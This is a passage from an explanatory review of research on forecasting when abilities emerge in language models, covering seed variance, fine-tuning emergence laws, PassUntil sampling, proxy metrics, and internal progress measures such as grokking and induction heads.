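Scores on broader tests vary much less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 runs at the same five sizes and found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training. But on the hardest tests no model did better than guessing, so those tests could not have revealed a split.

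Models with similar scores also gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On two science tests, it settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 63%. Luck affected many individual answers but largely cancelled out in the total scores.

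*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports less stable results. Its eight 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly on several tests, even when trained on the same data in the same order, but were fairly consistent on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. The effect of chance therefore depends heavily on the test.

The largest models in these studies had 7 billion parameters. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten of them at Meta on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the random seed that set the parameters' starting values. The models' final HellaSwag scores averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores averaged 12%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

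All ten models scored close to 25% on MMLU, so the experiment stopped before this ability appeared. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of the option letters, the average rose to 37%. The models evidently had some of the knowledge but could not yet use the exam's format. A 13-billion-parameter model did jump suddenly on the standard version, after about 800 billion tokens and with about seven times as much compute. But the researchers trained only one such model, so nobody knows whether a model trained from another seed would have jumped at the same point, or at all.

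### Why larger models might succeed more often

Results on a much simpler problem suggest why size helps. The problem can be pictured as a light bulb wired to a few of a hundred switches, where flipping any connected switch turns the bulb on or off. The task is to work out which switches are connected from examples of switch positions and whether the bulb was on. Knowing only some of the connected switches doesn't help predict the bulb's state, so there is no gradual progress to guide learning.

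Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, trained 50 small networks on this kind of problem for each combination of network width and amount of data. A larger share succeeded when either increased. In their explanation, a few neurons happen to start with random values that suit the problem, and these learn it from fewer examples. A wider network is more likely to contain such a neuron. Their mathematics also implies that, when resources are scarce, the highest possible chance of success is roughly proportional to the product of network size, training steps and data.

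A simplified calculation shows how this could affect larger models. If each neuron has a 0.1% chance of a lucky start, and one lucky neuron is enough, a network with r neurons succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999ʳ. That is about 10% with 100 neurons, 39% with 500 and 80% with 1,600, much like the three models at the start of this section. With 5,000 neurons it is over 99%. The chance rises gradually, but roughly tripling the size of a network that usually succeeds makes failure very rare. Real abilities may need several lucky events, which could change the shape of the rise.

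### Many abrupt skills, one smooth curve

If models learn skills abruptly and partly by luck, it may seem odd that their loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given piece or lacks it. Some pieces are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The chance that the k-th piece helps to predict a given token follows a power law:

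pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

A model that has learned the first n pieces still loses accuracy wherever it needs one of the others. If every missing piece adds the same amount of loss each time it is needed, the loss above the floor is proportional to the sum of pₖ over the missing pieces, which is approximately proportional to n^−α. If each piece also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss follows a power law in size, as researchers observe.

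When a model has learned n pieces, learning one more reduces the loss above the floor by a fraction of about α/n. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in Pythia models. For a model that has learned 1,000 pieces, the next would reduce that loss by less than 0.01%, which is too little to notice.

The researchers demonstrated this with a network that had to learn 500 versions of the light-bulb problem, some much more common than others. Its loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found similar hidden changes in a model learning to add three-digit numbers. They separated the changes in loss into different directions of movement in the model's parameters and could then identify when the model learned to carry a digit, which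 was not visible in the ordinary loss curves.

It is less clear that the theory describes language models in general. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on about 10 million tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many pieces of knowledge. They also say that learning might be gradual, and that some sharp drops could be noise because they had only one seed per size. The two groups of scores in the Harvard experiments support the idea of separate pieces, at least for some skills. The three-layer grammar models, which mostly scored around 70%, fit it less well.

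In the theory's basic form, chance plays no part, because models learn skills in a fixed order. The theory also suggests a way to make definite predictions. If a model needs a certain number of relevant examples to learn a skill, a skill that is useful one-tenth as often will need ten times as much training text. But Michaud and colleagues found that their light-bulb results were noisier when they varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because the starting values affected which versions a network learned.

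Adding luck to the theory makes the loss only slightly harder to predict. Suppose 100 equally useful skills are within a model's reach, and it has an independent 50% chance of learning each. About 95% of the time it will learn between 40 and 60 of them, so their total effect on loss varies little between seeds, even though the particular skills it learns are unpredictable.

### What a forecaster can say

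Near the threshold, a forecaster should give a probability. If the true chance of success is 40%, someone who predicts failure will be wrong in 40% of runs, even if she knows the model's size, data and average loss. Zhao and colleagues recommend separately forecasting the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. Well above the threshold, the chance is often so close to 100% that a definite prediction is reasonable, though the grammar task shows that size alone doesn't always bring it that close. A definite prediction is also reasonable below the minimum size, where every run fails.

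Tiny differences at the start of training can decide whether a model gains a skill, much as they decide the outcome in the sandpile that some seismologists use as a model of the Earth's crust. But unlike a particular avalanche in a larger sandpile, a particular skill can become nearly certain in a larger model. AI forecasters can also estimate the odds directly by repeating the training run.

Luck in a single training run matters less when forecasting whether any developer will have a model with a given ability. If five developers each train one model with an independent 40% chance of learning it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. The true figure could be lower, because developers who use similar data and methods would not have independent results. Still, it may be easier to forecast when an ability will first appear in any model than whether one training run will produce it.

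All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than today's best. Each of Meta's ten runs used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, while Google's PaLM used about 280 times as much in 2022. No developer appears to have published repeated pre-training runs of a frontier model. A frontier model is probably far above the threshold for most familiar skills, but it may be close to the threshold for the new skills that concern policymakers. For example, Mythos Preview's success in attacking Firefox doesn't show whether the same training with another seed would have produced an equally capable model.

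After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Repeated runs of this kind are rare too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports three runs whose estimated final performance varied by only about 0.02. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) reports eight runs with the best training method. In six of them, the model learned to solve most of the test equations, with an average score of 0.83, but in the other two the score stayed at around 0.02. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. A developer who can afford only one large run has to estimate its chance of success from smaller models or from signs in the run itself.

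## Warning signs in the behaviour of models that still fail a task

An ability that is about to appear in larger models may already affect how smaller ones behave, even while they still fail. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) sets a strict test for such warning signs, in which a forecaster has only models that score at chance on a task and must predict how much better models have to become before they begin to succeed. This is much harder than extending a curve that has already started to rise, because a model can score at chance whether success is close or far away. The forecaster therefore has to measure something other than the ordinary score.

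### Teaching the task to weaker models

Models often fail a task when given a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) but succeed after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of that task. Snell and colleagues compared the two methods in OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using checkpoints from throughout training. Few-shot scores stayed at chance until the pre-training loss fell to a certain level. After fine-tuning, scores began to rise at a higher loss, so weaker models also scored above chance. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models could learn the task.

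For a fixed number of fine-tuning examples, they describe the scores with a curve called a ReLU, which is flat at first and then rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A is the slope of the rise. E is the point of emergence, the loss below which scores start to improve. It depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, through what the researchers call an emergence law:

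E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

They estimate k, α, C, A and B from the scores of many fine-tuned models. To forecast when models will succeed without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt.

Suppose k is 0.05, α is 1 and C is 1.8, with natural logarithms. Models begin to succeed at a loss of 2.23 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, and at 2.11 after 500. A forecaster whose best model has a loss of 2.0 can observe both thresholds. For a prompt with five examples, the law gives a threshold of 1.88, which none of her models has reached.

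Snell and colleagues fitted the law to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and checked it against the larger models. They used four tests: the MMLU exam, the GSM8K set of school maths problems, the common-sense test CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the best estimate was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms.)

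They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The table converts their results into time using the growth rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which in November 2026 estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020.

| Test | Compute needed for emergence, relative to the best model in the forecast | Time for frontier compute to grow that much |
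|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5 months |

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for yearly growth in training compute, so compute takes about 9 to 12 months to quadruple. This may take longer in future, because part of the growth comes from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their longest economical length, about nine months, around 2027. Without growth from longer runs, quadrupling would take about 13 months.

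Several months' warning would be useful, but a developer could go beyond the forecast's range with a single new model. If that model uses thirty times the compute of the last, a forecast that extends to four times the compute covers only the first part of the increase. Better training data or methods would also shorten the warning if they lowered the loss for a given amount of compute.

An error of 0.1 nats is also larger than it sounds. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues equate a fall of 0.15 nats with an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. By that conversion, 0.1 nats corresponds to a nearly threefold increase in model size, though the increase would be smaller for small models, whose loss falls faster. A forecaster who always predicted a threshold 0.1 nats below her best model's loss would pass the same test whenever the true threshold was no more than 0.2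 nats below that loss.

The researchers also knew that models had acquired all four abilities, and they compared possible formulas on the same four tests, which may make the one they chose look more accurate than it is. Some error is probably unavoidable. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same ability can appear at different points in training, or never, depending on the random seed.

The method gives a probability distribution as well as a single estimate. The researchers drew 100,000 sets of values for the law's constants, favouring those that fitted the data, and calculated the threshold each set implied. The distribution generally peaked near the true threshold and had a longer tail towards later emergence. This distribution is a forecast in the seismologists' sense, but four tests are far too few to show whether its probabilities are calibrated.

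Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost always fail APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned three LLaMA 2 models on APPS and forecast that the ability to solve these problems would most likely emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test the forecast on.

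Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, had little success with a related method. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and compared the scores with those of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same amount of text. Of the seven measures they tried, the fine-tuned scores were among the worst predictors of the larger models' results. This is evidence against using fine-tuning to predict far ahead, but it doesn't refute the emergence law. Koh and colleagues used the fine-tuned scores directly, and the larger models had 13 and 32 times as much compute, well beyond Snell and colleagues' best result of a factor of four.

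### Counting rare successes

OpenAI made a well-known forecast of a model's abilities while it was still training GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast its results on the HumanEval programming test. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups, according to how well smaller models had done on them. It relied on an approximate power law:

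average of −log(pass rate) = a × C^(−b)

C is training compute, the pass rate is the share of successful attempts at a problem, and a and b are constants. OpenAI recorded its forecasts before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group of problems was very accurate, and the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

At the current growth rate, a thousandfold increase in compute takes more than four years, so this forecast covered a much longer range than an emergence law does. But OpenAI was answering an easier question, because the formula needs problems that every smaller model can solve at least once in a large number of attempts, which means the curve had already begun to rise. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as the one measured by Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model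 can judge a bet without being swayed by how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Weak models succeed more often than ordinary tests suggest. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called PassUntil, in which a model attempts a problem until it has succeeded once or twice or reached a limit of up to 100,000 attempts. Its estimated success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 50,000 attempts and one that solves it once in 5,000 would both score zero on almost any ordinary test, but PassUntil can usually distinguish them.

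The researchers trained two series of models and used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of one with 2.4 billion. They fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the results. Besides HumanEval, they used Date Understanding, in which a model works out dates, and Emoji Movie, in which it names a film from a row of emojis.

| Test | Forecast | Actual | Error relative to actual rate |
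|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% too low |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% too high |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% too high |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% too high |

The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues emphasise is the best of these four results. Their extrapolation was also short. Since they gave larger models proportionally more text, the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. But they did show that models that seem to fail completely can be improving steadily and measurably.

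On other tasks, the success rate rose faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model must learn an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the growth in success rate accelerated with model size. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. The researchers proved that needing several reasoning steps would slow growth, so it cannot explain the acceleration. They suggest that a model may contain more than one mechanism for solving a task, and that one that is useless in small models may improve faster and eventually become the main one.

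Suppose one mechanism gives a success rate of e^(−5N^−0.2), and another gives e^(−20N^−0.8), where N is model size relative to the smallest model. A model's success rate is the higher of the two. As N goes from 1 to 10, the first mechanism raises the success rate from 0.7% to 4.3%. A forecaster who extends this curve expects about 14% at N = 100, but by then the second mechanism gives the higher rate, about 61%. Hu and colleagues tested this explanation only loosely, with 20 questions per task. If it is right, even a perfectly measured early trend can be a poor guide to a later jump.

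PassUntil also can't yet handle multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, which hides any real ability that would succeed only once in a thousand tries.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's approach on public models. The researchers forecast how well the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, would do on two sets of maths problems. On GSM8K, forecasts from compute became reliable only when they included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When the researchers instead forecast the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts, they needed models with about a thirtieth of it.

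Within a factor of a hundred, the typical error was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the success rate. If the true rate were 1%, a forecast with that error would be about 0.6% or 1.6%. This supports OpenAI's claim that such scores are predictable well in advance, though over a hundredfold range rather than the thousandfold range OpenAI reported.

### Following an expert's solution

A model that never solves a problem may still assign high probability to a good next step, given the earlier ones. Researchers can test for this by measuring the probability it assigns to each token of an expert's complete solution. This takes one pass through the text, whereas PassUntil may need thousands of attempts.

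Koh and colleagues built a measure called rBridge on this idea. They took solutions written by a leading model and gave more weight to the tokens it was most confident about, because these tend to matter more for the answer than formatting does. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of their 1-billion-parameter model drifted downward during training, but its loss on the solutions improved smoothly. Across six reasoning tests, rBridge tracked the larger models' scores better on average than any of the six alternatives. However, fitting the relationship between rBridge and those scores required some of the scores themselves, so this experiment did not forecast an ability that no model had yet shown.

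In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried 80 ways of summarising a model's reaction to an expert's solution. Some give more weight to rare words, and others to places where the model is uncertain. In one experiment, they used the first 6% of a 7-billion-parameter model's training to forecast its final scores on ten multiple-choice tests. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

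With 80 measures to choose from, some will fit by luck, as some earthquake precursors did. Patel and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing each measure on early checkpoints and judging it on the final one. But this method gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests, and all ten forecasts concern a single training run. The researchers have not yet used it to forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests, where early scores are most likely to be at chance.

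They also found that rBridge did not work everywhere. When they used it to rank 18 models from six families by reasoning ability, its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. Ordinary loss achieved 0.36, and a combination of their own measures achieved 0.81. Koh and colleagues had designed rBridge to compare models from the same series, so this was a harder test, but a signal that works within one developer's models may still fail on another's.

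### Sorting questions by difficulty

A flat average score can hide opposite trends in different groups of questions. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions in MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by how badly the smaller models did. They scored each answer by how far the probability the model gave the correct option fell short of 100%.

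As training compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. Below a certain amount of compute, the two trends roughly cancelled out and the average barely moved. Above it, both groups improved and the average rose quickly. Wu and Lo saw similar patterns on five other tests.

Some hard questions contain a trap. One asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option an average probability of only 18%, and gave 29% to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't". A model has to understand the question moderately well to make this mistake, so a falling score can be a sign of progress.

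To turn this pattern into a forecast, Wu and Lo sorted the questions into three groups by difficulty and fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups, using only models below the threshold. They then extended the two curves, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. This method predicted the rise on MMLU, but a standard S-shaped curve did not. The standard curve also gave a decent forecast on arithmetic, but it missed how sharply performance would accelerate.

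This is weaker evidence than the emergence law, because the researchers picked the threshold by eye from a chart that included the larger models, and chose curve shapes to fit the pattern they had already seen. A forecaster working in advance could do neither. The curve for the easy questions is also a fifth-degree polynomial, which can swing wildly outside the range of the data.

Du and colleagues' objection to the Brier score applies here too, because a model can score better by becoming less confident. Some of the early rises and falls may therefore reflect changes in confidence.

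### Learning from earlier training runs

Wu and Lo had to choose each curve's shape in advance. A neural network can instead learn the usual shapes from past training runs, which might help with the many tasks that don't follow a simple formula (only 39% of the 46 tasks in the earlier reanalysis followed one). In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues at New York University trained such a network, called NeuNeu, on 9,504 accuracy curves from public models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

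NeuNeu, a neural network, forecasts a model's scores for the rest of a training run from its scores in the first 20% and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the model's true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on 13 tasks left out of its training.

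It also gives 80% intervals, which contained the true score 77.6% of the time. This is much better evidence of calibration than Snell and colleagues could get from four thresholds, and it suggests that AI forecasters can learn reliable odds from a large public record of training runs.

NeuNeu might still miss the jumps. Suppose scores on 63 of the 66 tasks stay within about one point of their earlier trend and the other three jump by 20 points. A forecaster who extends every trend would miss all three jumps but still have an average error of about 1.9 points, slightly less than NeuNeu's. To show that the network can predict jumps, researchers would have to report its results separately for tasks that were still at chance when the forecast began. About 90% of its improvement over the standard formula came from learning the shapes of past accuracy curves, which may not help much when the new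 curve has so far been flat. The network has also not been tested on tasks in which a model writes its own answer, such as programming.

### Abilities that nobody has thought to test

All these methods require someone to name the ability first. Fine-tuning needs examples of the task, PassUntil needs a way to check answers, and NeuNeu needs scores from early in the run. Players of AI Dungeon discovered that its model would discuss any subject, and these methods could have helped the game's makers only if someone had already thought to test for that.

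A broad set of tests would leave fewer gaps, and it may be possible to limit the work involved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes research on a "small-bench", a selection of tasks whose results predict those on a much larger set. NeuNeu's success on the 13 unfamiliar tasks also suggests that curves for different tests have a lot in common. But in both cases somebody had already written the tests, so these results only show that known abilities can be forecast with less work.

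Fine-tuning for every ability in a large collection would take a lot of computing. If each emergence law took ten checkpoints and six amounts of data, the 204 tests in BIG-bench would require more than 12,000 fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning on many tasks at once would take fewer runs, but Snell and colleagues warn that it often does little to improve a model's general abilities when data are limited. They also expect fine-tuning to work less well for AI agents, which may have to combine many skills. A model could then have most of the skills for a cyberattack without any single-task test showing that it was close to succeeding.

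Broad tests could still help estimate how often surprises occur. If scores on 10 of 200 varied tests jump between one generation of models and the next, a forecaster might guess that about 5% of similar but untested abilities jumped as well, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 9%. Seismologists similarly estimate a rate for a whole area where they haven't mapped the faults. The guess would be unreliable if the untested abilities differed greatly from the tested ones, which is a risk because researchers mostly write tests for abilities they already expect.

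## Warning signs inside models during training

The methods described so far rely mainly on a model's outputs, but researchers can also look inside the model. This gives them a large advantage over seismologists, whose best instruments at Parkfield could only measure the ground at or near the surface. An AI developer can read every parameter at every step of training, as well as the activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text.

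Researchers can also continue training several times from the same checkpoint, changing one thing each time, such as the order of the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes one of these forked-run experiments, in which forks made early in training could end in quite different solutions, while later forks ended in closely related ones. Much of the outcome was therefore settled partway through the run. Something in the parameters at that point must have determined it, so a warning sign may exist even for jumps that look random from outside the model.

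The problem is finding it among millions or billions of numbers, some of which will change before any jump by coincidence.

### Hidden progress on a simple problem

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied the light-bulb problem, in which a network must work out which few of many switches control a bulb. Their small networks did no better than guessing for a long time, then suddenly solved the problem.

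Training does not seem to find the right combination by trying combinations at random. With 50 switches, 3 of them connected, there are 19,600 combinations. A random search would be as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so a few runs would finish almost immediately. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no such early successes. The timing also depended much more on a network's starting values than on the examples it saw afterwards.

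Barak and colleagues found that each update strengthens the connections to the switches that determine the answer slightly more than the others. While accuracy was flat, the largest change in any connection since the start of training kept growing. It behaved differently in networks trained on random answers, where there was nothing to learn. The researchers call this kind of number a progress measure, meaning that it is calculated from the model's internal state and helps predict how long success will take.

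They also analysed a simplified network mathematically. In a version with three connected switches, each in its own group, the strength w of the connection to each of them starts at 1 and grows at a rate of w². The solution is w = 1/(1 − t), with time measured so that w would become infinite at t = 1. The connections to the other switches stay at 1. If each group has 101 switches, the network's accuracy is approximately:

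| Time (t) | w | 1/w | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 | 93% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.02 | 100% |

Accuracy hardly moves until t = 0.8, but 1/w falls in a straight line from the start. Someone who plotted 1/w while the network was still guessing could extend the line to zero and predict the jump. But they would need to know the growth formula, which Barak and colleagues derived from the mathematics of this one problem, and nobody has such a formula for programming or hacking.

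### Grokking

The most detailed example of a progress measure comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, starts to answer new ones correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer network with roughly 230,000 parameters to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

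By examining the finished network, they worked out how it did the addition. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It does this on five circles at once, each with its own frequency, which is how many times the angle goes round as the number runs from 0 to 112. For the sum a + b, the score the network gives each possible answer c is approximately:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

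The sum runs over the five frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and αₖ is the weight of frequency k. All five waves peak together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues then went back through the training run and computed two progress measures. For the excluded loss, they removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured its loss on the training examples. Removing them barely changes the loss while the network relies on memorization, but raises it more as the network comes to depend on the circles. For the restricted loss, they kept only these frequencies and measured how well the network performed.

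| Passes through the training data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 passes before the sudden improvement, which is a very long lead. But the researchers could calculate it only after training, because they needed the finished network to identify which five frequencies to remove. They also measured how concentrated the network's parameters were in a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance. That measure rose sharply only during the last phase, when the jump was already under way. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when such a jump will happen.

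Since then, researchers have looked for signals that don't depend on understanding the finished network. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use only the loss from the first few passes through the data. If it oscillates in a certain way, they expect grokking to occur much later in training. This is closer to a real forecast, although it predicts only whether grokking will happen, not when.

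*ILDR* (2026) measures how clearly the network's internal states separate into groups for different answers. In one experiment, the signal appeared at step 3,800, before grokking at step 5,100. An alarm based on the overall size of the parameters went off at step 5,500, after the jump. But before the jump, the ILDR measure's standard deviation was larger than its average, so a simple threshold could easily cause false alarms.

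Other researchers have tried measures of how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) applies such a measure to two small language-like tasks, with a minimum level for the alarm to screen out early noise. But *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that such measures, even in combination, did not predict which runs would grok. The size of the signal separated runs that grokked from runs that didn't, but only in hindsight. A signal that comes before every jump but also appears in runs without one produces false alarms.

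*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) sets a better standard by reporting the false-alarm rate together with the lead time for networks learning clock addition. Readers can then see how many false alarms they would have to accept to get an earlier warning.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. A network usually groks after thousands of passes through a small set of examples, while developers usually train a language model on most of its text only once or a few times. Barez and colleagues say nobody has shown that the numerical results hold for language models.

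### Induction heads

Language models show at least one well-studied jump in ability during training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training at Anthropic. Every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The researchers measured this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there.

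Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, formed in the same period. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. An induction head depends on another head, in an earlier layer, that records which token came before each token.

To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the design of the network so that a single layer could do both jobs. One-layer models, which otherwise never gained the ability, then did so, and larger models gained it earlier. Removing the heads from small trained models also greatly reduced the ability. This is good evidence that the heads caused the improvement, but they appeared at the same time as the ability, so they gave no warning of it. The researchers had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, too few to detect whether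 the heads formed slightly earlier. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), which follows a small model much more closely, also finds that the heads form as the loss drops.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that the attention pattern always changed slightly before the model began to complete repeated sequences correctly. Part of this lead comes from strict scoring, because the right token can rise from last place to second in the model's ranking without affecting accuracy.

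Their more useful result needs no warning sign at all. The number of training tokens at which induction heads form is approximately:

tokens = 570,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of text sequences in each training update, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 400 million tokens. It fits models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size makes no significant difference. The formula's results correlated with the observed timing at 0.986, though part of this correlation is automatic because B and C are used to calculate both. A developer could use the formula before training starts, much as engineers use a scaling law.

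Aoyama and colleagues' formula may not hold for other kinds of training. According to the formula, doubling the sequence length reduces the number of updates needed by about a third. But *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified task mathematically and finds that learning time grows with the square of the sequence length, so doubling the length quadruples the time. Aoyama and colleagues could fit their formula because they watched the same ability appear in dozens of runs, which is impossible for an ability that no model has yet shown.

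### Random timing and copied attention patterns

Baherwani and colleagues also found such jumps in Pythia training runs, with models of up to 410 million parameters. Besides the number-copying test described earlier, they used three others. A model had to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or work out that John is giving something to Mary and not to himself. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the right token the highest probability.

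The jump again came at a partly random time, and on average earlier in larger models. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose steeply between two consecutive checkpoints, so strict scoring did not create the jump. Attention patterns relevant to the task appeared at the same time. In the copying test, for example, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy.

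Baherwani and colleagues then used patching to test whether these patterns caused the jump. An attention head's output is S × V, where S contains the attention pattern (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and V contains the information it takes from them. They took the last checkpoint without the ability and replaced S in one head with S from the next checkpoint, which had it, leaving V and everything else unchanged. After trying this with every head, they patched the 16 most effective heads together, which restored most of the older checkpoint's missing performance.

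This shows a cause that appears at the same time as the ability. It gives no advance warning, because the researchers needed a checkpoint that already had the ability in order to get the patterns. The checkpoints saved later in training were also 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment could not have detected a lead shorter than that.

It does show that the rest of the mechanism was in place just before the jump. A researcher could patch the same patterns into much older checkpoints to test whether this readiness develops early enough to give a warning. If patching began to work 20,000 steps before the jump, for instance, she might be able to find a progress measure for the readiness itself. But to use this on a new model, she would have to know the right patterns before the model learned them.

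Even within one ability, the timing varied between examples, so the same model might learn to copy one sequence long before another. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads most effective for different copying examples overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, but they were far from identical. A warning based on one example could therefore be wrong about another.

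Baherwani and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, each output depended on 3 of 16 inputs. The networks learned the outputs one at a time, in a different order for each random seed. In one sudden improvement they examined closely, two attention heads settled on the right inputs at the same moment. With 32 inputs, the networks still hadn't solved most versions of the task after 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the correct pattern, the flat period before the jump almost disappeared. Longer sequences therefore delay a jump by making the pattern harder to find, while more attention heads help.

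These results are better suited to estimating a hazard rate, the chance that a run still lacking a skill will learn it within a given number of steps, than to predicting when it will. Suppose 3 of 10 runs have learned a skill by step 20,000 and 3 of the other 7 learn it by step 40,000. A new run that still lacks the skill at step 20,000 then has about a 43% chance of learning it in the next 20,000 steps, with a 95% interval of 10% to 82%. The results come from elementary tests of Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the rates for advanced abilities in large models could be very different.

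### Information that the model doesn't use yet

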